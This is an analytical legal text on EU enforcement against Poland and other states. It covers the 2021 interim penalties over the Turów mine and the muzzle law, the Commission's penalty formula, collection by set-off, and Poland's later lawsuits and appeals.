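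In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Order of the Vice-President of the Court of 27 October 2021* (2021), the Vice-President accepted part of Poland's defence: the July order did not require Poland to repeal anything, and a state may comply partly through its courts. But a state can't excuse a breach of EU law by pointing to its own legal system, and the duty to comply binds all its authorities. He added that Poland acknowledged that panels of the Disciplinary Chamber had breached the order. This shows the weakness of the defence more clearly than the general rule does, because Poland had let the chamber's members decide whether to stop when it was supposed to stop them. Parliament had also passed the muzzle law in eight days, so it could have acted quickly if the government had wanted it to.

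Poland then argued that most judges were complying, that higher courts could correct the exceptions, and that a state should not pay for individual rulings by independent judges. The Vice-President replied that Poland had produced no evidence of general compliance. Poland's last argument deserved a fuller answer, because a penalty that pushed a government to tell judges how to rule would damage the independence the Court wanted to protect. But the July order dealt with which body could hear a case and whether a judge could be punished for examining another court. Legislators can change such rules without changing any judgment, as Poland's did when they abolished the Disciplinary Chamber in July 2022.

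Poland also pointed out in its defence that it had taken similar measures after the April 2020 order and that the Commission had not sought a penalty then. The Vice-President held that this did not prove compliance with the July order and could not reduce the penalty. The ruling is sound in law, since the Commission can't release a state from an order of the Court. Still, the Commission had given Poland some reason to think that partial measures would be enough.

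Poland also argued that the reforms it planned within a year would leave the case without a purpose. The Vice-President answered that an intention to act later did not prevent harm in the meantime. Poland's parliament did abolish the chamber within that year, but the penalty had already been running for more than eight months, and nobody can tell what would have happened without it. The Vice-President also dismissed Poland's complaint that it could not respond because the Commission had not proposed an amount. He held that no rule required the Commission to propose one and that Poland was free to suggest its own.

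### The reduction to 500,000 euros

On 10 March 2023 Poland asked the Court to cancel the penalty, or at least change it, arguing that new legislation had brought it into full compliance. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Rule of law* (2023), the Vice-President found on 21 April that Poland had complied "to a significant extent", and he cut the penalty to 500,000 euros a day. Poland had abolished the Disciplinary Chamber and given judges better remedies against the chamber's decisions. But it had not immediately suspended the effects of those decisions, or shown that it had fully suspended the ban on examining a court's independence or the threat of discipline.

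The change applied only from the day he signed it. A judge can vary an interim measure when circumstances change, but not retroactively, so Poland owed the full rate for the nine months between abolishing the chamber and the new order. It had waited almost eight months to ask for a reduction. The rule gives a state a good reason to ask early. Because the penalty was a single sum for the whole list of obligations, even a government that had carried out most of them would get no relief until a judge had examined the changes.

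The lower rate ran for only about six weeks, because the Court gave its judgment on 5 June. A penalty under Article 279 stops on the day the Court confirms that the state broke EU law. To seek penalties from Poland for any breach after that date, the Commission would have needed to bring a new case under Article 260.

### One judge, brief reasons and no appeal

Poland asked for the Grand Chamber in both penalty cases of 2021, and the Vice-President refused both times. Under the Court's rules, the Vice-President chooses whether to decide a request for an interim order alone or pass it to the Court. In *Poland Tests EU Law Again* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Robert Grzeszczak points out that Article 16(3) of the Court's Statute requires it to sit as a Grand Chamber when a member state that is a party requests this, while Article 39 allows the President to decide interim requests.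 He accepts that Article 39 may be a special rule that takes precedence, but objects that the Vice-President never explained this in the Turów case.

The Białowieża order somewhat supports him. Poland relied on Article 16(3) there too, and the Court said it did not have to grant the request because it came so late. The Court would not have needed that reason if Article 16(3) never applied to interim proceedings.

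The objection has less force in the muzzle law case, where a single judge was enforcing positions his colleagues had already taken. The Grand Chamber had settled in 2017 that the Court could impose such penalties. On 15 July 2021, the day after the interim order, the Court had ruled in C-791/19 that the Disciplinary Chamber was not independent. The Vice-President explained that he was deciding only whether Poland had obeyed the July order, not whether the EU had any say over Polish courts. At Turów, no earlier ruling covered the mine, and a single judge ordered it to stop work and then imposed the first penalty of its kind.

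Grzeszczak's complaint about brief reasoning also fits Turów best. He notes that the Vice-President devoted only a few paragraphs to whether halting the mine was appropriate, mostly rejecting Poland's claims as unsubstantiated or financial, and did not explain in depth why a complete halt was necessary and proportionate. The July 2021 order, by contrast, has more than 140 paragraphs and addresses Poland's arguments point by point.

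The dates in the table give little support to the idea that a single judge would be faster. The day counts run from the request to the decision.

| Request | Made | Decided | Days | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop logging in Białowieża, provisional order | 20 July 2017 | 27 July 2017 | 7 | Vice-President |
| Penalty over Białowieża | 13 September 2017 | 20 November 2017 | 68 | Grand Chamber |
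| Suspend the Supreme Court retirement law, provisional order | 2 October 2018 | 19 October 2018 | 17 | Vice-President |
| Stop mining at Turów | 26 February 2021 | 21 May 2021 | 84 | Vice-President |
| Penalty over Turów | 7 June 2021 | 20 September 2021 | 105 | Vice-President |
| Suspend parts of the muzzle law | 1 April 2021 | 14 July 2021 | 104 | Vice-President |
| Penalty over the muzzle law | 7 September 2021 | 27 October 2021 | 50 | Vice-President |

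In 2017, fifteen judges took 68 days to hold a hearing and decide whether the Court had the power to impose a penalty. One judge took 105 days to use that power in the Turów case. A single judge was clearly faster than the fifteen only when issuing provisional orders without hearing Poland, in 2017 and 2018. Grzeszczak cites a comparison by Oktawian Kuc and Miłosz Gapsa, who put the first Turów order at 83 days. They found that panels of the European Court of Human Rights had granted interim measures between states within a single day, and that the International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea were also faster on average. The averages are harder to discount than the one-day orders. Disputes between states in Strasbourg have mostly come out of armed conflicts, and an order to protect civilians needs less technical evidence than one to close a mine, so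 the one-day orders are not a fair comparison.

Nobody can appeal against an interim order of the Court of Justice, because no higher court exists. A state can ask the Vice-President to cancel or change an order, as Poland did without success in October 2021 and with some success in April 2023. But the state has to show that circumstances have changed, so it can't use this request to correct a mistake in the original order.

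### Poland's claim for damages

Poland is also contesting the Turów orders through a claim for damages. On 21 May 2026, five years to the day after the order to stop mining, it sued the Court of Justice of the European Union, as an institution, in the General Court. It probably chose that date because claims for damages against the Union lapse after five years. In the case, T-308/26, Poland is seeking 68,591,910.95 euros plus interest, roughly what the Commission collected from it over Turów. The government that brought the claim supports European integration, unlike the one that refused to stop mining. The case was still at an early stage when Grzeszczak wrote about it in September 2026. Poland's appeals over how the Commission collected the million-euro penalty are separate, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearing* notice lists them for 8 September.

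Poland argues that the May 2021 order was wrong about whether the Czech Republic had an arguable case, ignored the requirement of necessity and treated the two sides unequally. It argues that the September order imposed a penalty without examining all the conditions for one. It also objects that it could not appeal against either order. The published summary contains no direct challenge to the use of a single judge.

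To win, Poland must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a legal rule, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. The General Court can dismiss the claim if any one of these is missing, without considering the others, so it may never examine how the Vice-President used Article 279. The causal link looks like the weakest part of the claim. Poland incurred the penalty by continuing to mine for months after a binding order to stop, and could have avoided it by complying. Poland will probably answer that complying would also have caused it losses, but those would be different from the loss it is claiming.

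The claim also puts the General Court in an awkward position. In *Kendrion*, in 2017, it ruled on a claim for damages against the Union, but that case concerned its own delay in reaching a judgment. Here it would have to review the substance of orders made by the Court of Justice, which would also hear any appeal. Grzeszczak points out that the General Court is a separate court with independent judges, so nobody would be reviewing their own ruling at first instance. But if the General Court examined the orders closely, it would be creating something like the appeal that the treaties leave out. If it refused, Poland would be right that nobody can review them.

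Grzeszczak proposes that the Vice-President refer interim requests between member states to the Grand Chamber by default, and decide alone only in exceptionally urgent cases. The Białowieża case shows that this can work. Within a week, one judge ordered Poland to stop logging, though the logging continued. The Grand Chamber's fifteen judges then heard Poland and decided on the penalty faster than one judge did in the Turów case.

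## How the size of a penalty is set

When the Commission asks for a daily penalty under Article 260, it works out the amount with a published formula. It has had one since 1996 and rewrote it in a 2023 communication, which Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Estonia* (2025) quotes at length. The formula multiplies four numbers:

daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × n

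- The flat rate is the same for every state. It was 3,000 euros a day in 2023 and 3,440 in 2025, and has been 3,560 since March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026).
- Seriousness runs from 1 to 20. It depends on how important the broken rules are and how much the breach harms the public and individuals.
- Duration runs from 1 to 3. The Commission counts 0.10 for each month between the first judgment and its decision to go back to court. The first ten months therefore add nothing, and the number stops rising after 30. The months that the second case then spends in court do not count.
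- The n factor stands for the state's ability to pay. It is the state's gross domestic product (GDP) divided by the average GDP of the member states. In 2026 it ranges from 0.03 for Malta to 6.49 for Germany, and Poland's is 1.27.

The Commission calculates a lump sum in much the same way. It multiplies a lower flat rate, now 1,190 euros, by seriousness, n and the number of days the breach has lasted. Each state also has a minimum lump sum; Poland's is 4,221,000 euros.

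Estonia, for example, was 13 months late in adopting an EU directive that protects whistleblowers. The Commission put seriousness at 10 and, with Estonia's n factor at 0.06, proposed a penalty of 3,000 × 10 × 1.3 × 0.06, or 2,340 euros a day.

### Why population no longer counts

The n factor has changed more than any other part of the formula. An older version took account of a state's weight in the EU's institutions as well as its GDP. In January 2022, in a case against Greece, the Court held that GDP should be the main factor and that institutional weight was not essential. The 2023 communication replaced institutional weight with population:

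n = (GDP ÷ average GDP)^(2/3) × (population ÷ average population)^(1/3)

The Commission said it counted population to keep the gap between large and small states within reasonable limits and to make the factor steadier, because population changes less than GDP from year to year.

The Court rejected this on 25 April 2024 in C-147/23, a case about Poland's failure to adopt the same whistleblower directive. It reasoned that the method assumed a link between a state's population and its capacity to pay, and that such a link does not necessarily exist. It also held that limiting the gaps between states could not justify using a measure that does not reflect ability to pay. The Commission amended its method in March 2025, and n has since depended on GDP alone (European Commission, *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions*, 2025).

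Poland gained from the change. It has about 8% of the EU's population but less than 5% of its GDP, so the 2023 method would give it a factor of roughly 1.5 today. The Court was right that a populous country with modest incomes can't pay more than its economy allows, but the Commission's concern about the gaps was also reasonable. On GDP alone, the formula can produce a daily penalty of at most 6,408 euros for Malta, or about 2.3 million a year, and a government could easily value a law at more than that.

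In the same judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the Commission's automatic score for seriousness. The Commission had given a 10 to every state that failed to notify any measures under a directive, arguing that all directives matter equally and that states deserve equal treatment. The Court held that an automatic score rules out a proportionate penalty, because the harm from a missing law depends on the directive and the country. It ordered Poland to pay 7 million euros, plus 40,000 euros for each day the failure continued. The Commission's 2025 amendment replaced only the part of the method about ability to pay.

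Later awards still followed the size of each economy. In March 2025 the Court ordered Germany to pay 34 million euros and the Czech Republic 2.3 million over the whistleblower directive, according to Courthouse News. Germany's sum was about 15 times the Czech one, and its n factor that year was 13 times as high.

### What the formula gives for Poland

With the 2026 figures, the flat rate multiplied by Poland's n factor is 3,560 × 1.27, or about 4,521 euros a day. The other two factors can multiply that by at most 60.

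| Breach by Poland | Seriousness | Duration | Euros a day | Euros a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mildest, up to ten months old | 1 | 1 | 4,521 | 1.7 million |
| Middling, 13 months old | 10 | 1.3 | 58,776 | 21 million |
| The gravest, up to ten months old | 20 | 1 | 90,424 | 33 million |
| The gravest, 30 months old or more | 20 | 3 | 271,272 | 99 million |
| Penalty of October 2021, for comparison | none | none | 1,000,000 | 365 million |

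The million euros a day was therefore almost four times the most the formula could produce for Poland in 2026. Poland had been ignoring the July 2021 order for just over three months, which would put duration at 1 and lower the ceiling to about 90,000 euros. The formula could not have produced a million for Poland in 2021 either. The flat rate was then 2,683 euros, so n would have had to be about 6.2, close to Germany's current factor. On the 2026 figures, the formula can reach a million euros a day only for Germany.

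The formula did not apply in 2021, because the Commission wrote it for Article 260 and the Vice-President was acting under Article 279. The large difference between the sums still matters because both procedures are meant to make a government comply.

### Portugal, within the formula's range

Portugal's case is an example of ordinary delay. In September 2019 the Court found that Portugal had failed to give 61 nature sites the protection required by the EU's Habitats Directive. The Commission sued again in September 2024, and by March 2025 the government had adopted only 6 of the 61 decrees it needed. On 5 March 2026 the Court ordered Portugal to pay a lump sum of 10 million euros, plus 41,250 euros a day, or 750 euros for each of the other 55 sites. The daily sum falls by that amount each time Portugal brings a site into compliance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's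 *Twofold failure to fulfil obligations* (2026).

The Court justified the amounts by the richness of Portugal's wildlife, the length of the breach and the country's ability to pay. The amounts are close to what the formula gives. With the 2026 figures, a seriousness score of 9 and the maximum duration give about 41,300 euros a day, and the same score gives a lump sum of about 10.9 million euros. The judges may not have used the formula, but the match suggests that a government could predict its penalty fairly well in a routine case.

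Portugal is charged per site, so it has a reason to finish protecting each one, which Poland's single daily sum did not provide. Each unprotected site costs Portugal about 274,000 euros a year. That is probably more than it costs to draft a decree, but perhaps less than it costs to manage the land properly.

### Hungary, far outside it

Hungary's case began with two "transit zones" on the Serbian border, where it required people arriving from Serbia to apply for asylum. It let very few in, only two a day by January 2018 according to Verfassungsblog's *Rule of Law Chickens Coming Home to Roost* (2024), and it expelled people without the safeguards in EU law. The Court ruled against these practices in December 2020. Hungary closed the zones but kept the rules on expulsion. It also made some people go to a Hungarian embassy abroad and declare their wish to apply for asylum before they could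 enter the country. The Court ruled in 2023 that this was another breach.

The Commission proposed a daily penalty of 16,393 euros for Hungary, using a seriousness of 13, a duration of 1 and an n factor of 0.47. Duration was 1 because the Commission had decided to go back to court only ten months after the first judgment, so the formula produces a smaller penalty when the Commission acts quickly. On 13 June 2024 the Court set the penalty at a million euros a day, about 61 times the proposal, and added a lump sum of 200 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asylum policy* (2024) divides the daily sum into 900,000 euros for the breaches of asylum procedure and 100,000 for the expulsions, so Hungary could save a tenth of it by correcting the expulsion rules alone.

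In *Introductory Note to Case C-123/22, Comm'n v. Hung*, the legal scholar Gavin Barrett puts the lump sum at more than 191 times the Commission's request. That comparison uses the minimum the Commission asked for, 1,044,000 euros, but its request was for 5,468 euros for each day between the first judgment and the second, or about 7 million euros in total. The Court's award was still extraordinary, at nearly 29 times that amount.

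Barrett counts twelve reasons in the judgment for treating the breach as so serious. They come down to a few main points:

- Hungary had ignored a judgment for more than three years, which the Court considers serious in itself in a union based on law.
- It had deliberately avoided applying a whole common policy, by preventing people from applying for asylum at all. The Court called this "unprecedented and exceptionally serious".
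- It had shifted the work and cost of receiving asylum seekers onto the other member states, contrary to the principle of solidarity.
- It had broken asylum law repeatedly, and had prolonged the embassy rule after losing the first case.
- It had said that it would wait for a ruling from its own constitutional court before complying.

The Court acknowledged that Hungary had never before faced a case under Article 260, but gave this little weight. It also rejected Hungary's argument about migration and the war in Ukraine, because Hungary hadn't explained how either had stopped it from changing its laws.

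These reasons justify a heavy penalty, but the judgment does not explain why the figure is 200 million euros rather than 100 million or 400 million. The Court said only that the Commission's proposal was "a useful point of reference" and that it was free to choose the amount needed to make Hungary comply. Five judges decided the case, without a written opinion from an Advocate General. The Court said that it considered Hungary's GDP, yet the daily penalty is the same as Poland's in 2021, although Poland's economy is about four times as large. An equally heavy penalty for Poland, relative to GDP, would have been about four million euros a day.

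The table compares four daily penalties with the highest amount the formula allows for each state, using 2026 figures throughout.

| Penalty | Formula's maximum | Amount set by the Court | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, whistleblower directive, 2024 | 271,272 | 40,000 | 0.15 |
| Portugal, nature sites, 2026 | 91,848 | 41,250 | 0.45 |
| Poland, interim order on judges, 2021 | 271,272 | 1,000,000 | 3.7 |
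| Hungary, asylum, 2024 | 66,216 | 1,000,000 | 15 |

The two low ratios come from cases where the government was late in complying, and the two high ones from cases where it had refused to comply. The Commission's scale leaves little room to raise a penalty for refusal. Even a seriousness coefficient of 20, the maximum, would have raised its proposal for Hungary only to about 25,000 euros a day. The Court could set a higher penalty because the Commission's proposal under Article 260(2) does not bind it.

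### When defiance pays

The Commission says that a penalty must be higher than the benefit a state gains from its breach. A simple inequality expresses the condition. Let B be the benefit the government sees in continuing, P the daily penalty, T the number of days it expects to pay, q the chance that the EU actually collects, and C all the other costs, such as lost investment or quarrels with allies. The government gains by defying the Court when

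B > P × T × q + C

Suppose a government values a law at 400,000 euros a day and faces no other costs. If a penalty of 500,000 euros a day is certain to be collected, the government repeals the law. If the chance of collection is only one half, the expected cost falls to 250,000 euros a day and the government keeps the law. The Court would then have to impose more than 800,000 euros a day to get the law repealed.

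None of the four numbers in the Commission's formula measures B. Seriousness reflects the harm to others, and n reflects what the state can afford. This hardly matters when a state is late implementing a directive, since the government gains little from the delay. But when a policy helps a party win elections, or a law gives it control over judges, B may be very large, and no outsider can measure it. The Commission proposed a penalty for Hungary of about 6 million euros a year, which would have worked only if the government valued its asylum policy at less than that. The Court's penalty comes to 365 million euros a year, which is less than 0.2% of Hungary's annual output but large enough for a finance minister to notice.

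Barrett argues that the Commission released 10 billion euros in frozen funds, equal to 27 years of the daily penalty, to stop Hungary from vetoing EU policy on Ukraine. The Commission said it released the money because Hungary had reformed its judiciary. If Barrett is right, a defiant member state can gain far more from its veto than any realistic daily penalty would cost it.

The inequality also shows that the lump sum and the daily penalty have different effects. Once the Court has imposed a lump sum, the state owes it whether or not it complies, so it can only discourage future breaches. The daily penalty gives the state a reason to end the current breach, but under Article 260 it starts only with the second judgment. Spread over the six and a half years between Portugal's two judgments, its lump sum comes to about 4,200 euros a day, a tenth of what it has owed since, so delay cost it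 little. Verfassungsblog's *Fourteen Years for a Mere Designation* (2026) argues that enforcement takes too long, even for such basic obligations.

### Who pays

The penalty comes out of the state budget, so taxpayers pay it rather than the ministers who chose to defy the Court. The Commission recovered about 320 million euros from Poland for mid-July 2022 to early June 2023, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That is less than nine euros per person, which few voters would notice.

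Later governments may also have to pay, because a daily penalty continues after an election until the state complies. A minister who expects to lose office in a year has reason to count only that year's payments, so T is smaller in his calculation than it is for the country. Disputes over the money can continue under a new government too. In May 2024 the General Court rejected Poland's challenge to the collection of 68.5 million euros over the Turów mine, months after the government that brought the challenge had left office (Notes from Poland, *EU court rejects Poland's complaint over unpaid coal mine fines*, 2024). Infringement cases are brought against states and cannot lead to fines on ministers. Opposition parties can campaign on the running total, though, which may be the most direct way a penalty affects the people responsible.

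### A price for breaking the rule

Critics object that fixed penalties let a government pay to continue a breach. If it knows it will owe a million euros a day, it can budget 365 million a year and carry on. Paying does not release a state from its legal obligation, but a government might still behave this way. The Commission's formula adds to the problem because it fixes the duration of the breach when the Commission decides to sue, so a state that holds out for ten years pays the same amount on the last day as on the first.

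For some breaches, letting a state pay to continue might be tolerable if the payment made up for the harm. EU penalties are not designed to do that. The money goes to the EU budget, while the harm in Poland fell on suspended judges and on people whose cases came before compromised courts. Hungary's case comes closer to compensation, because the member states that took in more asylum seekers share the EU budget. But the people refused a hearing at the border receive nothing.

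A penalty that rose over time would be harder to treat as a price, because a government couldn't know how much it would eventually pay. The Court appears free to impose one. It said in the Hungarian case that it could choose both the amount and the form of a penalty, and it made Portugal's fall with each site brought into compliance. But a rising penalty would soon conflict with the requirement that the sum be proportionate to the breach and to the state's ability to pay. It also wouldn't deter a government that expected never to pay, since raising P has no effect when q is zero.

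## Collecting a penalty from a state that refuses to pay

Poland paid neither of the penalties that the Court of Justice imposed on it in 2021. The Commission collected both by set-off, deducting what Poland owed from money the EU owed Poland. It began in February 2022 with the penalty over the Turów mine, and according to Notes from Poland (2025) the EU had never used such a measure before. Set-off does not need the government's cooperation. A state that objects has to sue the Commission, which keeps the money in the meantime.

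### From the court's order to the deduction

The treaties contain no detailed rules on how a state should pay a penalty for ignoring an interim order. In the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), five judges worked out the answer from other provisions. Article 279 lets the Court order a state to pay the Commission, and Article 317 makes the Commission responsible for carrying out the EU budget. The Commission must therefore recover the money under the budget's ordinary rules on debts, which at the time were in the 2018 Financial Regulation. Articles 101 and 102 of that regulation provide for set-off. For the penalty over the muzzle law, the procedure ran as follows:

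1. From 3 November 2021, the day Poland received the penalty order, the Commission entered a debt of one million euros a day in its accounts.
2. About once a month it wrote to Poland asking for the latest sum and warning that it would otherwise use set-off. Two of these letters went out on 27 July and 29 August 2022.
3. When no payment came, it sent a formal notice demanding the sum with default interest.
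4. It then took a set-off decision, which told Poland what debt it would deduct and from which claims. The decisions for the two summer letters are dated 12 October and 23 November 2022.
5. Finally it paid Poland that much less than it owed. In the Turów case it announced that it would do this ten working days after notifying Poland, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to withhold EU funds allocated to Poland*.

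The Commission took roughly 11 to 15 weeks to go from a letter to a set-off decision. The delay cost Poland very little. In January 2023 the Commission decided to deduct 60,270,027.40 euros for 60 days of penalty, of which less than half a percent was interest. In the meantime the government could use the money and tell voters that it hadn't paid. Set-off cancels most of the benefit of refusing, but it does not make refusing worse than paying on time.

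The January deduction came out of a claim under the European Agricultural Guarantee Fund, which finances farm subsidies. The EU reimburses governments for subsidies they have already paid to farmers, so a deduction leaves a gap in the national budget and the farmers keep their money. That is fair to the farmers, but it gives them no reason to press the government to comply.

Without set-off the Commission would have had few options. EUmonitor's list of the headings of the regulation's neighbouring articles includes a separate recovery procedure for debtors who don't pay voluntarily. But Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU makes the Commission's payment orders enforceable only against "persons other than States". The Commission can therefore use a national court to seize the assets of a company that ignores a fine, but not those of a government.

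### Counting the two debts

The penalty over the Turów mine ran from 20 September 2021 to 3 February 2022, which is 137 days at 500,000 euros a day, or 68.5 million euros. The Commission collected it through five decisions between 7 February and 16 May 2022, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty* (2024). Poland's claim for damages over the mine is about 92,000 euros higher, and the difference is probably default interest.

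Newspapers usually put the muzzle law penalty at 320.2 million euros, a figure from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025). That figure includes interest and covers only the six set-off decisions that Poland challenged in three lawsuits. The whole penalty was much larger, and the table counts it by the day, before interest.

| Period | Days | Euros a day | Debt in million euros | Part of the three lawsuits |
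|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2021 to 27 June 2022 | 237 | 1,000,000 | 237.0 | No |
| 28 June to 14 July 2022 | 17 | 1,000,000 | 17.0 | Apparently |
| 15 July 2022 to 20 April 2023 | 280 | 1,000,000 | 280.0 | Yes |
| 21 April to 4 June 2023 | 45 | 500,000 | 22.5 | Yes |
| Total | 579 | | 556.5 | |

The second row is an inference. Officially the lawsuits cover 15 July 2022 to 4 June 2023, but the debt for those days comes to only 302.5 million euros, 17.7 million less than the published figure. Interest can't explain the gap if the Commission was adding less than half a percent. A better explanation is that the lawsuits also cover 17 earlier days. In the first contested decisions, the Commission recovered 63.21 million euros for a period that supposedly ran from 15 July to 29 August, which is 46 days. At a million euros a day, that sum is 63 days of penalty and a little interest. The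 Commission was writing about once a month, so its letter of 27 July probably went back to late June. Adding those 17 days brings the debt to 319.5 million euros, and interest accounts for the remaining 0.7 million.

The two penalties together cost Poland about 625 million euros before interest.

### Why partial compliance earned no discount

The Commission first argued that the General Court could not hear Poland's lawsuits because they were about whether Poland had obeyed the July 2021 order, which only the judge responsible for interim orders could decide. The Court of Justice, rather than the General Court, hears challenges to the collection of a penalty under Article 260. The General Court read this exception strictly and held that it did not cover penalties under Article 279. Poland therefore litigated the collection of the penalty twice, before the General Court and then on appeal,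 although it could not appeal the penalty itself.

Poland mainly argued that no penalty could accrue after 15 July 2022, when a new law abolishing the Disciplinary Chamber took effect. It had told the Commission on 15 June that this law would satisfy the order. The Commission replied on 20 July that Poland had made progress but had not fully complied. The General Court did not assess the law independently but relied on the Vice-President's April 2023 finding that Poland had still not fully complied, so the penalty had continued to accrue.

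Poland also relied on its Constitutional Tribunal's ruling that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers, an argument the General Court dismissed in two paragraphs. If that argument had been right, Poland would have owed nothing from the start. Yet in these cases it did not contest the 237 million euros that the Commission had collected for the first eight months, which suggests that its lawyers had more confidence in the argument based on the new law.

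As a fallback, Poland asked for a refund of half the penalty for the period from July 2022 to 20 April 2023, about 140 million euros. The law behind the April 2023 reduction had been in force since July 2022, so Poland argued that the Commission should have charged the lower rate from then on. It said the Commission had a duty to keep checking how far Poland had complied and to adjust its deductions accordingly.

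The General Court rejected this too. The reduction was not retroactive, Poland could have asked for it sooner, and nothing in the treaties lets the Commission change an amount a judge has set. The judges dismissed the third lawsuit, T-1033/23, on the same day. The summary of *Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber) of 5 February 2025* (General Court of the European Union, 2025) again lists partial compliance as irrelevant to the Commission's duty to recover the debt.

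The General Court accepted the April 2023 decision as proof that Poland had not fully complied in 2022, but not as proof that half the penalty would have been enough that year. This is uncomfortable but defensible, because whether Poland had complied is a question of fact about the past, while the amount of a penalty is a choice that only the interim judge can make. Denying the Commission any discretion also has a practical justification. If the Commission could lower a penalty in return for partial compliance, every defiant government would try to negotiate the amount, and the Commission would be bargaining over a judge's order with a government whose votes it needs on other matters. The drawback is that the state must go back to the judge for relief, which a government that publicly denied the Court's authority may have found hard to do.

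### The settlement over Turów

The Czech Republic and Poland settled their dispute on 3 February 2022. Poland agreed to pay compensation, and the mine stayed open. On the same day an Advocate General proposed that the Court find Poland in breach over the mine's licence. The Court removed the case from its register the next day, so it never ruled on the breach, and the penalty stopped. Three days later the Commission took its first set-off decision, for about 15 million euros.

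Poland argued that the settlement had retroactively cancelled the debt. It asked the Vice-President to cancel the penalty order, but he refused in May 2022. It also challenged the deductions in the General Court, which ruled against it on 29 May 2024. The judges reasoned that a penalty meant to secure respect for EU law would not serve its purpose if a state could escape it by having the case withdrawn. Poland appealed the judgment.

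On 10 July 2025 Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court to side with Poland and annul the deductions. Interim orders exist to protect the final judgment, she reasoned, so they depend on the main case, which the parties can end by agreement (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Kokott*, 2025). Once they do, there will be no final judgment to protect, and in her view every interim measure, including the penalty, lapses retroactively. Keeping the money would turn the penalty into a punishment for disobeying the interim order.

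The Court disagreed on 22 January 2026, in case C-554/24 P. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026), it held that the daily penalty serves the general interest in the effective application of EU law, and that the money goes to the EU budget for that reason. Not even a judge can cancel a penalty retroactively, so the parties could not do so by contract, and the settlement did not cancel Poland's debt. The Court also described the penalty as preventive, not punitive.

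Kokott and the Court disagree about whom the penalty belongs to. Kokott treats it as part of a dispute between two states, who may drop it with the rest of the case. In the Court's view, although the Czech Republic asked for the penalty, the Union as a whole had an interest in Poland's compliance, and the Czech government couldn't waive that interest. Kokott's reading follows more closely from the Court's argument in the Białowieża case, which justified these penalties as a way to protect the final judgment. The Court's reading works better in practice. If a settlement erased the debt, a state could ignore an interim order for months and then pay its neighbour to withdraw the case. The neighbour could charge more as the debt grew, and money due to the EU budget would go into the settlement instead.

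The word "preventive" is less convincing. The order to stop mining at Turów had lapsed by 2022, so collecting 68.5 million euros could no longer prevent any mining there. It could only convince governments that future penalties would be collected too, and such deterrence is a large part of what punishment does.

### The pending appeals

Poland also appealed the 2025 judgments on the muzzle law penalty. The Court of Justice of the European Union joined the two appeals, C-296/25 P and C-297/25 P, and heard them on 8 September 2026. No opinion or judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026. Poland should recover about 320 million euros if it wins on its main argument, and about 140 million if it wins only on its fallback argument.

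The January 2026 ruling weakened the fallback, because the Court confirmed that a judge cannot change a penalty retroactively. Poland can still argue that the Commission should have adjusted the sums itself. If the Court accepted that, the Commission would have to measure a government's progress before each deduction, and the government could challenge each measurement. When the Polish government announced the appeals, its Europe minister, Adam Szłapka, acknowledged that they would be very difficult.

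### Who bore the cost

Neither side of Polish politics told voters that its own decisions had cost them the money. Szłapka, whose coalition under Donald Tusk replaced Law and Justice in December 2023, called the penalty "entirely the responsibility of Law and Justice" but said the government would use every legal possibility to recover the money. Tusk's government also pursued the Turów appeal, which its predecessor had brought, until it lost. Notes from Poland (2026) reported that Anna Zalewska, a former Law and Justice minister, then blamed Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president.

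Tusk's government paid for its predecessor's defiance mostly indirectly, by inheriting a state budget that had lost about 625 million euros, along with the lawsuits over that money. Baldari (2025), in *EU Court of Justice*, used the headline "Poland must pay 320 million euros" for the February 2025 judgments, though the Commission already had the money. Notes from Poland dates the end of the deductions to June 2023. The last ones probably came a little later, given how long the Commission took over each, but Law and Justice was almost certainly still in office, because Poland sued over them before the end of that year.

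Set-off therefore made the party that defied the Court bear some of the cost while it still governed. If the Commission had waited for the courts to approve each deduction, the whole bill would have fallen, after the election, on a new government that had promised to end the dispute.

### Where set-off would stop working

The EU can't collect more by set-off than it owes the state. This hardly mattered for Poland, because the EU was paying it well over ten billion euros a year and the penalty came to 365 million. The limit would matter more if the EU had also frozen most of a state's funds. The EU does not currently owe a state money that it has lawfully suspended, so freezing funds leaves less from which to collect the penalty.

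The Commission can also use set-off against a net contributor, a state that pays more into the EU budget than it receives. Germany pays in far more than it gets back, but it still receives billions in farm subsidies and other funds, from which the Commission could deduct a penalty. A net contributor is, however, better placed than a net recipient to retaliate by withholding the same sum from its own contribution. Suppose the EU owes a state 18 billion euros a year and that state owes 7 billion in contributions. If each side keeps deducting from what it owes the other, the state runs out of money to withhold first, when the EU still has 11 billion left to withhold. If the EU instead owes a state 12 billion and that state owes 30 billion, the EU runs out first, and the state can still withhold 18 billion.

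Withholding contributions to the EU budget would be a serious new breach of EU law, and the Commission could bring an infringement case over it. But the state could refuse to pay any penalty in that case too. A large net contributor that pays the Court's penalties does so for reasons other than the threat of forced collection, such as the value of the single market to its companies or the risk that its own courts would object.

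A state that leaves the EU would escape set-off gradually. The Commission could deduct penalties from the last payments due to the state, but after that it would depend on what the state had agreed to in its withdrawal treaty. The United Kingdom accepted a financial settlement when it left in 2020, partly because it wanted a trade agreement afterwards. Leaving to avoid a penalty would have made no financial sense for Poland, which would have lost many times the amount in EU funds. It could make sense for a state that receives little EU money and already doubts the value of membership.

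## National judges as enforcers, and what happens when they are captured

Most enforcement of EU law goes through national courts and needs neither the Commission nor a penalty. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, any national court may send questions to the Court of Justice, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must do so unless the answer is already clear.

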